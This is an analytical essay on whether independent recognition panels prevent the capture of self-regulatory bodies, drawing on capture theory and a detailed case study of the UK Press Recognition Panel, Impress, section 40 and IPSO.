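# Independent recognition panels for self-regulatory bodies, and whether they prevent capture

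## What a recognition panel does and what capture means

In self-regulation, an industry writes, administers and enforces rules for its own members, usually through a body that the member firms set up or pay for. This body, called here a self-regulatory body or self-regulator, may have the state's explicit support, but the state does not run it. A recognition panel is a second, independent body that tests the self-regulator against published criteria. If the self-regulator meets them, the panel grants recognition, a formal finding that it can later review or withdraw. The United Kingdom has the Press Recognition Panel for the press. Elsewhere, a government department or agency does similar work. "Overseer" here means either a recognition panel or such a department or agency.

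Governments like self-regulation because it costs them little and draws on knowledge that officials lack. *When Does Press Self-Regulation Work?* (Finkelstein and Tiffen, 2015) also lists the usual faults of self-regulation: it can shelter anti-competitive deals, it tends to be opaque, and many people find it too soft. The paper cites a 2000 Australian government taskforce, which thought self-regulation suitable where no strong public interest is at stake, failure would do little harm, and firms have a market reason to comply. The press, company auditing and hospital care do not meet these conditions well, yet governments have left large parts of all three to private bodies, and recognition is an attempt to make that arrangement acceptable.

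### From the bank to the court

Australian consumer finance, as Finkelstein and Tiffen described it in 2015, had every level of the chain. Suppose a bank refused to refund a fee that a customer thought it should not have charged. The bank needed a licence to operate from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, and to hold one it had to belong to an approved dispute resolution scheme. The customer could take the dispute to that scheme for free instead of suing. The scheme acted as the self-regulator, and ASIC oversaw it, approving schemes and requiring each to be accessible, independent, fair, accountable, effective and efficient. Above ASIC were Parliament, which can rewrite the law, and the courts, which can review whether an agency has acted fairly and rationally.

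When ASIC approved a scheme, it judged whether the scheme was fit to decide disputes, such as whether a bank owed a customer a refund. A body that recognises a scheme examines who appoints its decision-makers, what they can order and how their cases turn out, and it applies remedies to the scheme, whereas a bank regulator examines the bank's conduct and applies remedies to the bank. ASIC did both jobs, since it also licensed the banks. A recognition panel in the strict sense only oversees the self-regulator, so it cannot punish a firm for misconduct even if the self-regulator ignores the misconduct.

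In some industries, the body between the recognition panel and the firms is a certifier, an organisation that examines a firm and attests that it meets a standard. Recent plans would have certifiers oversee developers of artificial intelligence. Much of what they would examine is the developer's safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it applies when they appear. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

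### What counts as capture

Capture is the steady bending of a regulator's decisions towards the interests of those it regulates and away from the public it serves. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that as a rule regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

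Stigler started with American oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. Refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining. On this view, an industry most wants the state to use its power to coerce on the industry's behalf, above all to keep rivals out. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

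Stigler inferred purpose from effect: find out who gains from a rule and you know what the rule was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this far too easy. Every regulation moves money from somebody to somebody else, so a search for winners always succeeds. Their own definition requires that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry bring this about by its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture therefore owes three things:

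- an account of the public interest definite enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Famous cases look weaker under this test. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and is no evidence of what the Commission did. Later writers blamed incumbent stations for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, a case Moss and Carpenter discuss in their *Conclusion* to the same volume. A chapter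 by Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence that the stations were to blame. Every major group, including listeners and manufacturers, had wanted the same decision. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to passing the test, but even there they call proof of the industry's role elusive.

They admit that so high a bar will miss some real capture. Self-regulators pose a further difficulty, because an industry that designs its regulator to be weak from the start leaves no later shift to observe. Published recognition criteria help because they set out in advance what a body that served the public would look like, so an outsider can measure how far the regulator falls short even if it has never changed. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests a similar yardstick for state agencies, the public interest as expressed in statutes that Congress has passed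 and the courts have upheld. Proving capture also requires showing that the industry caused the shortfall.

Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter define with an inequality. Let *B* be a regulation's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the loss from capture, and *η* the least net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, and weak when the remaining net benefit is above *η*. With benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a threshold of zero, a loss of 30 is weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no rules, while a loss of 50 is strong capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and that repairing a captured regulation therefore usually makes more sense than abolishing it.

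Stigler described a captured regulator that shields incumbents from competition, but capture can also weaken regulation. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases in which organised firms make the rules, or their enforcement, weaker than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. Self-regulators can be captured in either way. A profession that controls admission can keep competitors out, while a body that enforces a code of conduct is more likely to enforce it too weakly.

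### Four ways in

*Appointments* are the simplest route to capture. An industry that founds its own regulator often chooses the people who run it, or can block those it dislikes. It doesn't need to appoint allies if it can reject candidates likely to cause it trouble. Who holds the top posts affects enforcement. In another chapter of the Carpenter and Moss volume, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the American mine safety agency measurably changed what the agency did, in addition to the influence of the mining companies.

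*Money* reaches a state agency mostly through campaign contributions to politicians, but it reaches a self-regulator directly because the members fund it. Fee dependence, the share of a certifier's or overseer's income that comes from those it judges, is a rough measure of this exposure. Money can also be used as a threat. Carpenter and Moss note models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation. For a voluntary body, the equivalent is a large member threatening to leave and stop paying its subscription.

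Control of the *rulebook* can make the other routes to capture unnecessary. Stigler cites the truck weight limits of the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Even honest enforcement of that rule would have helped the railways.

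The last route is *dependence on the industry for information and careers*. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, became a vice-president at a regulated company. They call capture in such cases plausible but unproven. Dependence can also lead to capture without a job offer. James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators who have adopted the industry's outlook so fully that they sincerely believe advancing its agenda serves the public. Nolan McCarty adds that in complicated fields such as finance, even a benevolent regulator must get its facts from the firms. The resulting decisions may favour industry and still be better than a ban or no regulation, so this route is the hardest to distinguish from honest regulation.

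### Why a second body might help

The best-known argument for bringing a third party into regulation comes from the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1991) starts from a dilemma that their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) sets out at more length. They treat regulation as a game in which the firm can comply or evade and the agency can be lenient or punitive. In a single round, the firm does better by evading and the agency by punishing, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation becomes possible when the two expect to meet repeatedly. But corruption and capture also need repeated meetings, which give both sides time to sound each other out and to collect on the bargain.

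An earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky, found that agencies were more cooperative and prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors had come from the industry. This could be healthy cooperation or capture, and the pattern alone doesn't show which. The standard precautions, such as rotating staff and narrowing their discretion, reduce both. A typical self-regulator has, by design, most of the features the study linked to cooperation, so it starts with both the benefits of close contact with the industry and the full risk of capture.

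Ayres and Braithwaite's solution, tripartism, keeps the regulator and firm close but adds a public interest group to watch them, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control. The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. To capture the regulator, a firm would then have to get its bargain past this group as well. The group could also enforce what the political scientist Robert Axelrod calls a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In Axelrod's simulations, metanorms made stable compliance much more likely.

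A recognition panel adopts only part of this. It can do little more than penalise a self-regulator that fails to act, which is the metanorm. It has no seat in negotiations with firms and cannot prosecute them. The paper describes its whole case as "purely theoretical", so it gives a reason to try a second tier but no evidence that one works.

An industry might also capture the overseer. The sociologist Susan Shapiro argued more generally that societies respond to failures of trust by adding guardians to watch the guardians, endlessly. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that public interest groups can go bad too. Their answer is "contestable guardianship", an idea borrowed from the economics of markets where a lone seller keeps its prices down for fear that a rival might enter. They argue that a watchdog would stay honest if information about its bargains were open to all and rivals stood ready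 to expose and replace it. Their example is an Australian consumer federation that could staff only about 50 of the national standards body's committees at a time. On others it declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts, and the standards body knew that it might turn up.

This answer works better for a field with many campaigning groups than for a recognition panel. Where one panel holds the sole power to recognise, no rival can threaten to replace it, so most of the discipline has to come from openness. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the two authors, argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their remedies are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better.

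Other work on divided oversight is mixed. Moss and Carpenter report an argument by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort that splitting information between regulators makes collusion harder, because a firm must reach a deal with more than one of them. But McCarty's work suggests that where expertise is scarce, two thinly staffed bodies may rely more heavily on industry insiders than one strong body would. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz think the White House office that reviews federal regulations is hard to capture because it deals with every industry. A panel devoted to one industry lacks that protection. So a second tier should help most when it has its own expertise and is not funded by the same firms as the body it oversees.

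### What a panel audits, and with what levers

A panel's audit covers independence, powers and performance. Independence concerns who appoints the self-regulator's board, who pays for it and who writes its code, which are the direct routes to capture. Powers are what the body may do to a member, such as demand documents, open a standards investigation (an inquiry on its own initiative, without a complaint) or impose a fine. Performance is whether it uses those powers. If an audit checks only independence and powers, a body with impeccable statutes can pass while doing little but settling individual complaints.

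A panel has at most five ways to find out what a self-regulator is doing and to insist that it change. *Criteria* come first, because a panel can fault a self-regulator only for what they cover. For example, a criterion that a self-regulator must be *able* to investigate does not require it ever to do so. *Access to records* determines whether the panel sees case files or only the self-regulator's summary of them. Ayres and Braithwaite list full access first among their conditions for the same reason.

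*Publication* brings the findings to people with more power than the panel. Moss and Carpenter cite the American Superfund law on toxic waste, which Congress passed in 1980 over the chemical industry's vehement objections after the contamination at Love Canal became national news. A report on the composition of an appointments committee will rarely attract that much attention.

A benefit tied to recognition gives the self-regulator a reason to care about the verdict. Without one, an industry can decline to apply. In the Australian example the benefit was decisive, because a bank could satisfy its licence only by joining a scheme that ASIC had approved.

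*Withdrawal* of recognition is a panel's most severe sanction and the most awkward to use. *Responsive Regulation* gives the example of drunk driving, where many police officers will decline to make arrests if the law makes prison mandatory. A panel may hesitate in the same way if its only sanction is to strip a whole industry of its recognised regulator. A severe sanction may still be useful even if it is rarely used. The Australian study found a group of agencies, including the central bank, that held enormous powers, hardly ever used them, and governed largely by persuasion, though its data could not show whether they governed well. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that a regulator needs smaller penalties as well, so that it can respond to each refusal slightly more severely. For a panel, that would mean public warnings, conditions with deadlines and shorter terms of recognition before removal.

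## The Press Recognition Panel in the United Kingdom

In July 2011 the British public learned that a private investigator hired by the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, had intercepted the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The paper's owner closed it within a week, and Prime Minister David Cameron asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to lead an inquiry into the press. Newspapers already paid for a self-regulator, the Press Complaints Commission. Their funding body had a large say in who chaired it, and serving editors sat on it. Leveson found that it had mediated complaints but had never really regulated standards. In November 2012 he recommended a new self-regulator, paid for by the industry but independent of it, and a second body to check its independence.

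### Why someone had to certify the regulator

Leveson hoped that publishers would set up the new regulator themselves and join it by choice. In part K, chapter 7 of the Leveson Inquiry's report, *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press*, he looked for incentives for them to join. He expected a quality mark to have little effect, because the publishers most eager to display one would be those that already had high standards.

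Legal costs looked like a more promising incentive to join. The regulator could offer cheap arbitration of libel and privacy claims. A judge deciding who should pay the lawyers in such a case could then consider whether the newspaper had offered arbitration or had forced the claimant into court by staying outside the system. Courts could also award punitive damages against a losing newspaper that had refused to join, and the data protection regulator could take membership into account when deciding how to deal with a publisher.

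Leveson's scheme depended on the regulator being "satisfactory", a word he called a significant flaw in the scheme. A judge in a libel case has no good way to tell a properly independent regulator from one that only claims to be independent. Leveson therefore proposed writing the requirements into law and having a recognition body certify that a regulator met them. This body would approve the independence of the appointments process, test the application, review the regulator after two years and then every three years, and carry out extra reviews in narrowly defined circumstances. It would have no part in regulating newspapers.

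Recognition was part of the plan mainly because the courts needed it before they could reward publishers for joining. But Leveson said he would want it even if every publisher joined, because it would show the public that the regulator was independent and would keep the regulator up to standard.

Leveson then had to decide who should recognise press regulators, and he was wary of creating a new body to do it. The work would be intermittent, but the decisions would be controversial and open to challenge in court. If the industry applied with the plan it had put to his inquiry, which he thought left publishers too much control, the recognition body would have to reject an application that most of the industry supported. He warned that a new body with a single role would be inexperienced and "might be in a weak position, vulnerable to press influence". Newspapers can also run hostile campaigns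 against anyone they see as a threat.

One alternative was recognition by parliament, as in Ireland, but Leveson didn't want the press negotiating its regulation with politicians. His adviser Shami Chakrabarti preferred the courts. He replied that a court only decides disputes that somebody brings to it, while recognition required a body that could make inquiries and discuss changes with the applicant.

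That left Ofcom, the statutory regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications. It had the staff, the standing and experience of approving industry regulators in other fields. Many people would object that it also regulated what broadcasters put on air, and that the government appointed its chair. Leveson thought the first objection was mainly about presentation, because recognition mostly concerns governance, and he pointed out that the industries Ofcom regulated accepted its independence. He recommended Ofcom. His second choice, which he found less attractive, was an independent commissioner supported by Ofcom officials.

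He also decided against requiring a regulator to cover a minimum share of the industry. A rule that it must cover more than half would have let a few large publishers block every plan but their own. Without a minimum, a regulator that covered hardly any of the industry could win recognition.

### The Royal Charter

Politicians rejected the Ofcom option. With support from all the main parties, the government instead used a Royal Charter to create the Press Recognition Panel, a new body with a single role, which was the arrangement Leveson had warned against. A Royal Charter is a formal grant from the monarch, also used to establish universities and the BBC. The monarch granted the panel's Charter in October 2013, and the panel came into existence in November 2014.

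The Charter protects the panel from interference mainly by keeping it distant from politicians and editors. The Commissioner for Public Appointments, who oversees how ministers fill public posts, set up a separate committee to choose the panel's members. The Charter bars editors, people involved in publishing news, serving politicians and civil servants from the panel. Changing the Charter takes a two-thirds majority of those voting in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish Parliament, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025).

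Publishers don't pay for the panel, and the Charter obliged the Exchequer to fund its first years. The panel therefore depends little on fees, but it relies on governments that have their own reasons to stay on good terms with newspapers.

A regulator that wants recognition must meet 29 criteria, numbered 1 to 23 with six more inserted among them. The Press Recognition Panel's *Cyclical review of the recognition of IMPRESS under the Royal Charter* (2025) reproduces them all, and most fall under the headings of independence, powers or performance.

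Under the independence criteria, an appointment panel must nominate the members of the regulator's board. Most of the panel must be clearly independent of the press, and no more than one of its members may be a current editor. The panel may put forward only as many names as there are vacancies, and the board must accept them all, so nobody can veto a candidate the industry dislikes. Serving editors may not sit on the board or help decide complaints. They may advise on the standards code, but the board has the final say. Funding settlements must last four or five years and be negotiated well in advance, which makes it harder for member publishers to threaten the budget during a dispute.

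A regulator must be able to hear complaints from the person affected, from a group, or from a third party concerned about accuracy. It must also be able to dictate the wording and placement of corrections and apologies, open standards investigations, and fine a publisher up to 1 per cent of turnover, capped at £1 million. It must offer arbitration of legal claims, but must not have the power to prevent publication.

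The criteria cover performance in less detail. Complaints must be free, and the regulator must record every breach it finds and publish the figures for each title. It must run a whistleblowing hotline for journalists who feel under pressure to break the code. Its annual report must summarise any investigations it has carried out, but no criterion requires it to carry out any.

### The 2025 review of Impress

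The panel has recognised only one regulator, Impress, which mostly serves small and independent publishers. It recognised Impress in October 2016 and reviewed it in 2019, 2022 and 2025.

Impress first submitted evidence that it still met the criteria, concentrating on what had changed since 2022. The panel invited the public to comment on that evidence and asked Impress's member publishers in writing for their views. The panel's staff made two visits to read case files and other documents, so they did not have to rely on the regulator's account of how it had handled complaints. The board's decision does not record how many files they read or how they chose them. The staff then wrote an assessment of each criterion, with a recommendation that the board was free to reject.

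The board met on 22 April 2025, with representatives of Impress present to answer questions. The board's chair, Kathryn Cearns, had members confirm that they had read the papers and had not discussed them beforehand. Members went through the evidence on all the criteria before expressing any view, then decided each criterion in turn.

Some of the questions were about how Impress had behaved. The board asked what Impress had done after a service failure in its handling of a complaint about *Derby News*, and found the response reasonable. The board also asked why some people avoid complaining directly to publishers, and whether they feared retribution. Impress replied that it lacked the data to know all the reasons.

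On enforcement, Impress said it was actively monitoring certain publishers and could investigate them if necessary. It had never fined a publisher, but said it was willing to if a case called for it. The board found the criterion met because the power existed. It had little choice, because the Charter forbids it to add requirements. Eight and a half years without a fine may be sensible for a regulator of small publishers, but a regulator too afraid of its members to fine them could meet the criterion by giving the same answer.

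A member of the public who had been the subject of an article had emailed the panel, alleging that Impress broke the criteria when it handled a complaint about the piece. Nobody had yet examined the evidence, but the board decided to go ahead with its decision on Impress. It could open a separate review later if the evidence supported the allegation, and waiting would have delayed the decision indefinitely.

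The board found that Impress met all 29 criteria and renewed its recognition. If it had found a failure, it could have withdrawn recognition after three months' written notice. It can also withdraw recognition when it has too little information to judge, which gives a regulator a strong reason to share information. The next review is due to begin in November 2028, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025).

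This is a serious audit, but it provides little evidence about capture by a powerful industry, because Impress has no powerful members. No national newspaper group has ever been in a position to threaten its budget or pressure its board. The panel has never audited a regulator backed by most of the industry, which is the case Leveson worried about.

### Section 40 and the price of staying out

Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which turned Leveson's idea about legal costs into law, was supposed to give large publishers a reason to join. It covered claims against news publishers for libel, slander, breach of confidence, misuse of private information, malicious falsehood and harassment.

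In an English civil case, the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a publisher that belonged to a recognised regulator would not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost, while a publisher that had chosen not to join one would have had to pay them even if it won. The judge could have departed from either rule if arbitration could not have resolved the dispute, or if another result was "just and equitable".

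Suppose a libel claim goes to trial and each side spends £200,000. This amount is plausible because a government estimate put the extra legal fees from section 40 at £12 million to £40 million across 126 cases a year, or about £95,000 to £317,000 a case. Officials warned against relying on those figures, however. The table shows the publisher's total legal bill, excluding damages and assuming that whoever has to pay the other side's costs pays them in full.

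| Result at trial | Ordinary rule | Publisher in a recognised regulator | Publisher outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim fails | £0 | £0 | £400,000 |
| Claim succeeds | £400,000 | £200,000 | £400,000 |

A publisher that fought ten such claims in a year and won seven would pay £1.2 million under the ordinary rule. It would pay £600,000 as a member of a recognised regulator and £4 million if it was not a member. Section 40 would therefore have raised costs most for publishers outside a recognised regulator that were sued often and usually won.

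It would also have given newspapers outside the system a reason to settle weak claims before trial. Paying a £50,000 claim would have saved money, since even a victory could cost the newspaper £400,000. Publishers said this would have a "chilling effect" on investigative reporting. The panel replied that any publisher could avoid the risk by joining a recognised regulator, and would then be better protected than before against rich people who sue to silence journalists.

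Leveson defended section 40 in a 2024 letter to the campaigning peer Baroness Hollins, arguing that it did not force publishers to pay when they won, because judges kept their discretion. That is true, but section 40 was harsher than his original proposal. In 2012 he had called making a successful newspaper pay the claimant's costs "one extreme", for cases where bringing the claim had been entirely reasonable. Section 40 made it the default unless the newspaper persuaded the judge otherwise.

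No judge ever had to apply section 40, because the Act said it would take effect only when a minister made a further order, and no minister did. The panel thinks this extra step was unnecessary, because the wording already protected publishers until there was a recognised regulator to join. It suspects the government wanted to keep section 40 as a bargaining chip.

In November 2016, a week after the panel recognised Impress, the government opened a consultation on whether to bring section 40 into force or repeal it. National newspapers printed coupons calling for repeal, which readers could cut out and send in. Leveson had feared a press campaign against a weak recognition body, but the newspapers campaigned against the incentive in section 40, which the panel could not protect.

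Ministers announced in March 2018 that they intended to repeal section 40, and they included the repeal in a Media Bill in November 2023. The government defeated an amendment that would have kept the protection for publishers that joined a recognised regulator and removed only the penalty for those that did not. After the prime minister called a general election on 22 May 2024, the parties agreed on which unfinished bills to pass before Parliament closed. Labour, which had once demanded that ministers bring section 40 into force, let the bill through, and it became law as the Media Act 2024 on 24 May.

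Changing the Charter required a two-thirds majority, but the incentive to seek recognition was in an ordinary Act, which a simple majority could repeal. Repealing the incentive did not affect the panel's independence, but left the panel with little to offer publishers.

One smaller incentive is still in force. Since November 2015, section 34 of the same Act has exposed publishers outside a recognised regulator to punitive damages. The panel says these publishers have largely avoided this risk by settling nearly every claim. The ordinary costs rules encourage claimants to settle, because a claimant who rejects an offer and then wins less at trial may have to pay both sides' costs. The actor Hugh Grant said he accepted an offer from Rupert Murdoch's newspaper group in 2024 because he might otherwise have faced a bill approaching £10 million, even if he proved every allegation.

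### Objections and replies

Many newspapers regard recognition as a disguised form of state licensing. Most national titles belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has never applied for recognition. IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* welcomed the repeal and described the worry that Parliament, "and by extension Government", could have gained a legal means to influence or control the press.

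Leveson had anticipated this objection. He observed that for fifty years Parliament had been anxious to avoid legislating on the press, whatever the scandal. He argued that a law setting up a recognition process could be used for nothing else, and that any tighter control would need a new Act, just as it would if no law existed. He also proposed a legal duty on ministers to uphold press freedom. He pointed to Ireland, where members of a press council recognised under statute can cite their membership when they defend libel cases. Several British publishers had joined that council without complaint, including Northern and Shell, which owned the *Daily Express* and had left the British regulator.

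Calling recognition itself "licensing" is an exaggeration. Anyone may publish without it, and the criteria forbid a regulator to block publication. They specify the subjects a regulator's code must cover, but not what the code must say about them. The charge is stronger against section 40. Leveson called his system voluntary, but he also wrote that powerful publishers should not be able to choose to stay out, and a £4 million legal bill comes close to compulsion. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to people who cannot afford to sue a newspaper.

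Impress's funding is a separate problem. Most of its money has come from the family trust of Max Mosley, through a charitable trust. Mosley, the former head of world motor racing, won a privacy case against the *News of the World* in 2008 and then campaigned for tighter press regulation. Many editors saw Impress as a regulator funded by an enemy of the press.

Impress's defenders answer that the charity separates the donor from the regulator, and that a donor who publishes no newspapers has no stories of his own to protect. A grant does mean that Impress need not depend on the publishers it judges. But Leveson had assumed that members would pay for their regulator, and a body that relies on one benefactor faces a different risk, because he or his trustees can stop paying. Impress still had a grant at the 2025 review. The panel checked that Impress's budget to 2029 was adequate and that money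 for two new subsidiaries would come from elsewhere.

The News Media Association, the trade body for newspaper publishers, took the panel to court over its decision to recognise Impress. It argued, among other things, that publishers had not formed Impress and that Impress's funding did not meet the Charter's terms. In October 2017 two High Court judges ruled that none of the association's six main arguments had any foundation. The association appealed, then withdrew and paid the panel's costs. Leveson had said that the recognition body's decisions would need to survive this kind of challenge, and the panel's decision held up better than he had feared.

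### Who joined

Impress had more than 120 publishers by early 2025, nearly all of them small, and the panel noted new members in its review that April. No national newspaper has joined. Most belong to IPSO, while the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handle complaints themselves. IPSO says in a news item on its *News & analysis* page that it "has not and does not intend to seek recognition".

The panel can't make IPSO apply for recognition, and it has no right to see IPSO's files. It can study and criticise the rulings IPSO publishes, as it did in *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026), but IPSO is free to ignore the criticism. The industry now shows little interest even in the panel's own work. When the panel consulted in late 2025 on how the Charter applies to online news and AI-generated material, it received one response, from Impress, according to its *Decision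 on guidance on the Royal Charter and online and digital news-related material*.

Leveson wrote that a new system should not count as effective unless it covered every significant news publisher. The current system has failed that test, and the panel agrees. It wrote in its 2025 report that it was meant to assure the public that regulators were holding publishers to account, but had been unable to do so since its creation.

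More than 35 organisations and individuals submitted evidence for the Press Recognition Panel's *10th Annual Report on the Recognition System*, published in February 2026. The panel concludes that inaccurate and intrusive reporting still causes serious harm, and that social media makes it worse by spreading misleading headlines far beyond their original readers. Most large publishers remain outside the recognition system, so nobody independently assesses how they are held to account, and formal investigations of wider problems are rare. The panel wants new incentives for publishers to join a recognised regulator, reform their existing regulators or set up another.

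The report also reviews polling in which 54 per cent of people wanted a press regulator independent of both government and industry, while 3 per cent wanted one run by the industry, according to The Canary's *Inaccurate, misleading and intrusive press reporting is causing serious harm* (2026). (*The Canary*, a left-wing news site, has been a member of Impress.) The panel has an interest in these conclusions because it has little purpose unless more publishers join. But the gap in coverage is documented, and IPSO doesn't dispute that it chooses to stay outside the recognition system.

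Some campaigners have given up on incentives. *Press regulation is the simplest test of whether Starmer will govern with integrity*, a 2026 opinion piece for LabourList, calls for a short law to make independent regulation compulsory for national newspapers. This would solve the coverage problem by abandoning the voluntary principle, and it would make the licensing objection much stronger.

In June 2026 the government published a consultation paper on making social media companies give prominence to trustworthy news. Julian Petley, in *Why the British Press Are Really Angry About the Government's Planned Media 'Prominence' Law*, notes that ministers still have to work out criteria for a "trustworthy news provider". Leveson had the same difficulty with the word "satisfactory", since someone has to decide which publishers are trustworthy before anyone can reward them. Recognition could supply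 part of the criteria, and a good position in people's news feeds might then give publishers who were never afraid of section 40 a new incentive to join a recognised regulator. The panel argued in its response to the consultation that the government cannot build a system for trusted news while ignoring how newspapers regulate themselves.

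## How a press regulator came to do little but handle complaints

IPSO, which most national newspapers chose over a recognised regulator, opened in September 2014. Its publishers had advertised it as the toughest regulator in the Western world. Unlike its predecessor, it could open standards investigations and fine a publisher up to £1 million. By October 2026 it had issued thousands of rulings on complaints but had used neither power.

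### The Press Complaints Commission

The press industry set up the regulator's predecessor, the Press Complaints Commission, in 1991 after a government committee under Sir David Calcutt called for reform. The industry adopted only the recommendations it liked. When Calcutt reviewed the Commission two years later, he described it as "set up by the industry, financed by the industry, dominated by the industry". The government decided not to compel further reform.

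Leveson reached much the same verdict in 2012, concluding that the Commission was "little more than a complaints-handling body" (quoted in Ramsay and Barnett, *IPSO: Regulator or Complaints Handler?*, 2021). It lacked the means to investigate properly, and it tended to act only to head off criticism of the press. Leveson also thought that the Commission did harm by calling itself a regulator, because people believed that somebody was regulating the press, which weakened the case for reform.

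A complaints body waits for somebody to object, then decides whether one article, or one reporter's behaviour, broke the code. But people whose voicemail a newspaper secretly intercepts usually don't know about it, so they don't complain. To discover that kind of misconduct, a regulator has to investigate without waiting for a complaint.

### The industry's plan of July 2012

Four months before Leveson reported, the industry gave him its own plan for replacing the Commission. The plan's author, Lord Black of Brentwood, chaired the Commission's funding body and had once been the Commission's director. Leveson spent 55 pages on the plan and found it met none of the criteria he had published that May. He called it "structured entirely around the interests and rights of the press".

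Ramsay and Barnett compared this plan with IPSO, the system the publishers later built. They took the 84 components of the plan that Leveson's report discusses and found 63 of them, or 75 per cent, in IPSO's articles, regulations and membership contract. Some passages match almost word for word, including the statement of the organisation's purpose. Leveson had accepted only 16 of the 84, and IPSO kept 13 of those. The other 50 that IPSO took from the plan were ones that Leveson had rejected or at least had not adopted.

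The count is limited because it gives a rule that complaints must be free the same weight as a rule about who controls the money, and because it shows where IPSO's rules came from rather than how well they work. Ramsay and Barnett concede that IPSO could in principle perform all its duties impeccably. IPSO also departed from the industry's plan on two points that mattered to Leveson, by keeping serving editors off its Complaints Committee and by giving the funding body less influence over appointments. But in 2019 the Media Standards Trust, a think tank for which Ramsay has also written, found that IPSO met only 13 of Leveson's 38 recommendations for a regulator. Seven of those 13 were already in the industry's plan.

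Three components that Leveson had accepted disappeared before IPSO opened. One would have put a named compliance officer at every title, whereas IPSO asks for one at every publisher, and the other two depended on a single word.

### From "or" to "and"

Under the industry's plan, the regulator could look into "serious or systemic" ethical breakdowns. Leveson's recommendations, a draft charter that the publishers proposed in April 2013, and their announcement of IPSO on 8 July all kept that phrase. IPSO's regulations, published that October, referred instead to "serious *and* systemic" breaches. According to Ramsay and Barnett, nobody has ever explained the change.

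If a regulator can investigate breaches that are "serious or systemic", it can act against a newspaper that invents one story about a murder suspect, which is a serious breach. It can also act against a website that runs a slightly misleading headline every fortnight, which is a systemic problem. If breaches must be "serious and systemic", it can investigate neither on this ground, only a publisher that habitually commits serious breaches. IPSO's rules don't define "serious" or "systemic", so a publisher under threat of investigation can dispute both terms.

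IPSO replied in 2019 that it saw no significant difference, because both phrases "imply serious wrongdoing at a publisher". This is hard to accept, since a long run of minor breaches passes the first test and fails the second. But Ramsay and Barnett overstate their case when they say that the change left IPSO with almost no ability to investigate. Regulation 53 of IPSO's rules gives four other grounds:

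- a publisher has failed to comply with the requirements of IPSO's Board;
- in exceptional circumstances, a publisher's practices raise substantial issues under the law or the Editors' Code, the industry's rules of conduct;
- a publisher's annual statement to IPSO reveals significant concerns;
- a report by a statutory authority identifies substantial problems.

A determined regulator could interpret "exceptional circumstances" broadly. The new wording restricts fines more tightly, because IPSO's guidance allows them only for breaches that are both serious and systemic.

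The industry's own earlier draft contained a stronger version of the rule, in wording that Leveson had endorsed. The publishers later moved away from that wording, and the documents show when. Claims that a new self-regulator has been captured usually lack an earlier, stronger version for comparison. It is less certain how much difference the change made, because other features of IPSO's design also lead it to handle complaints one at a time.

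### How the drift works

IPSO does little but handle complaints partly because its threshold for investigations is high and partly because its funding is limited. It has a £100,000 fund for investigations, an amount set in the industry's plan that Leveson thought too small. Publishers pay for IPSO through the Regulatory Funding Company, and in 2024 they agreed its budget for another five years. In a review released in January 2024, the Press Recognition Panel found that IPSO spent no more than the old Commission had, after inflation. IPSO's complaints team had seven people, no more than the Commission's, although IPSO received more complaints.

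IPSO's budget and staffing are on record, but their effect on investigations can only be inferred. IPSO has never opened an investigation, so nobody knows what one would cost or whether the publishers would have paid more for it. But IPSO dealt with 7,876 complaints in 2023, an average of more than four per team member every working day, which leaves little time for anything else.

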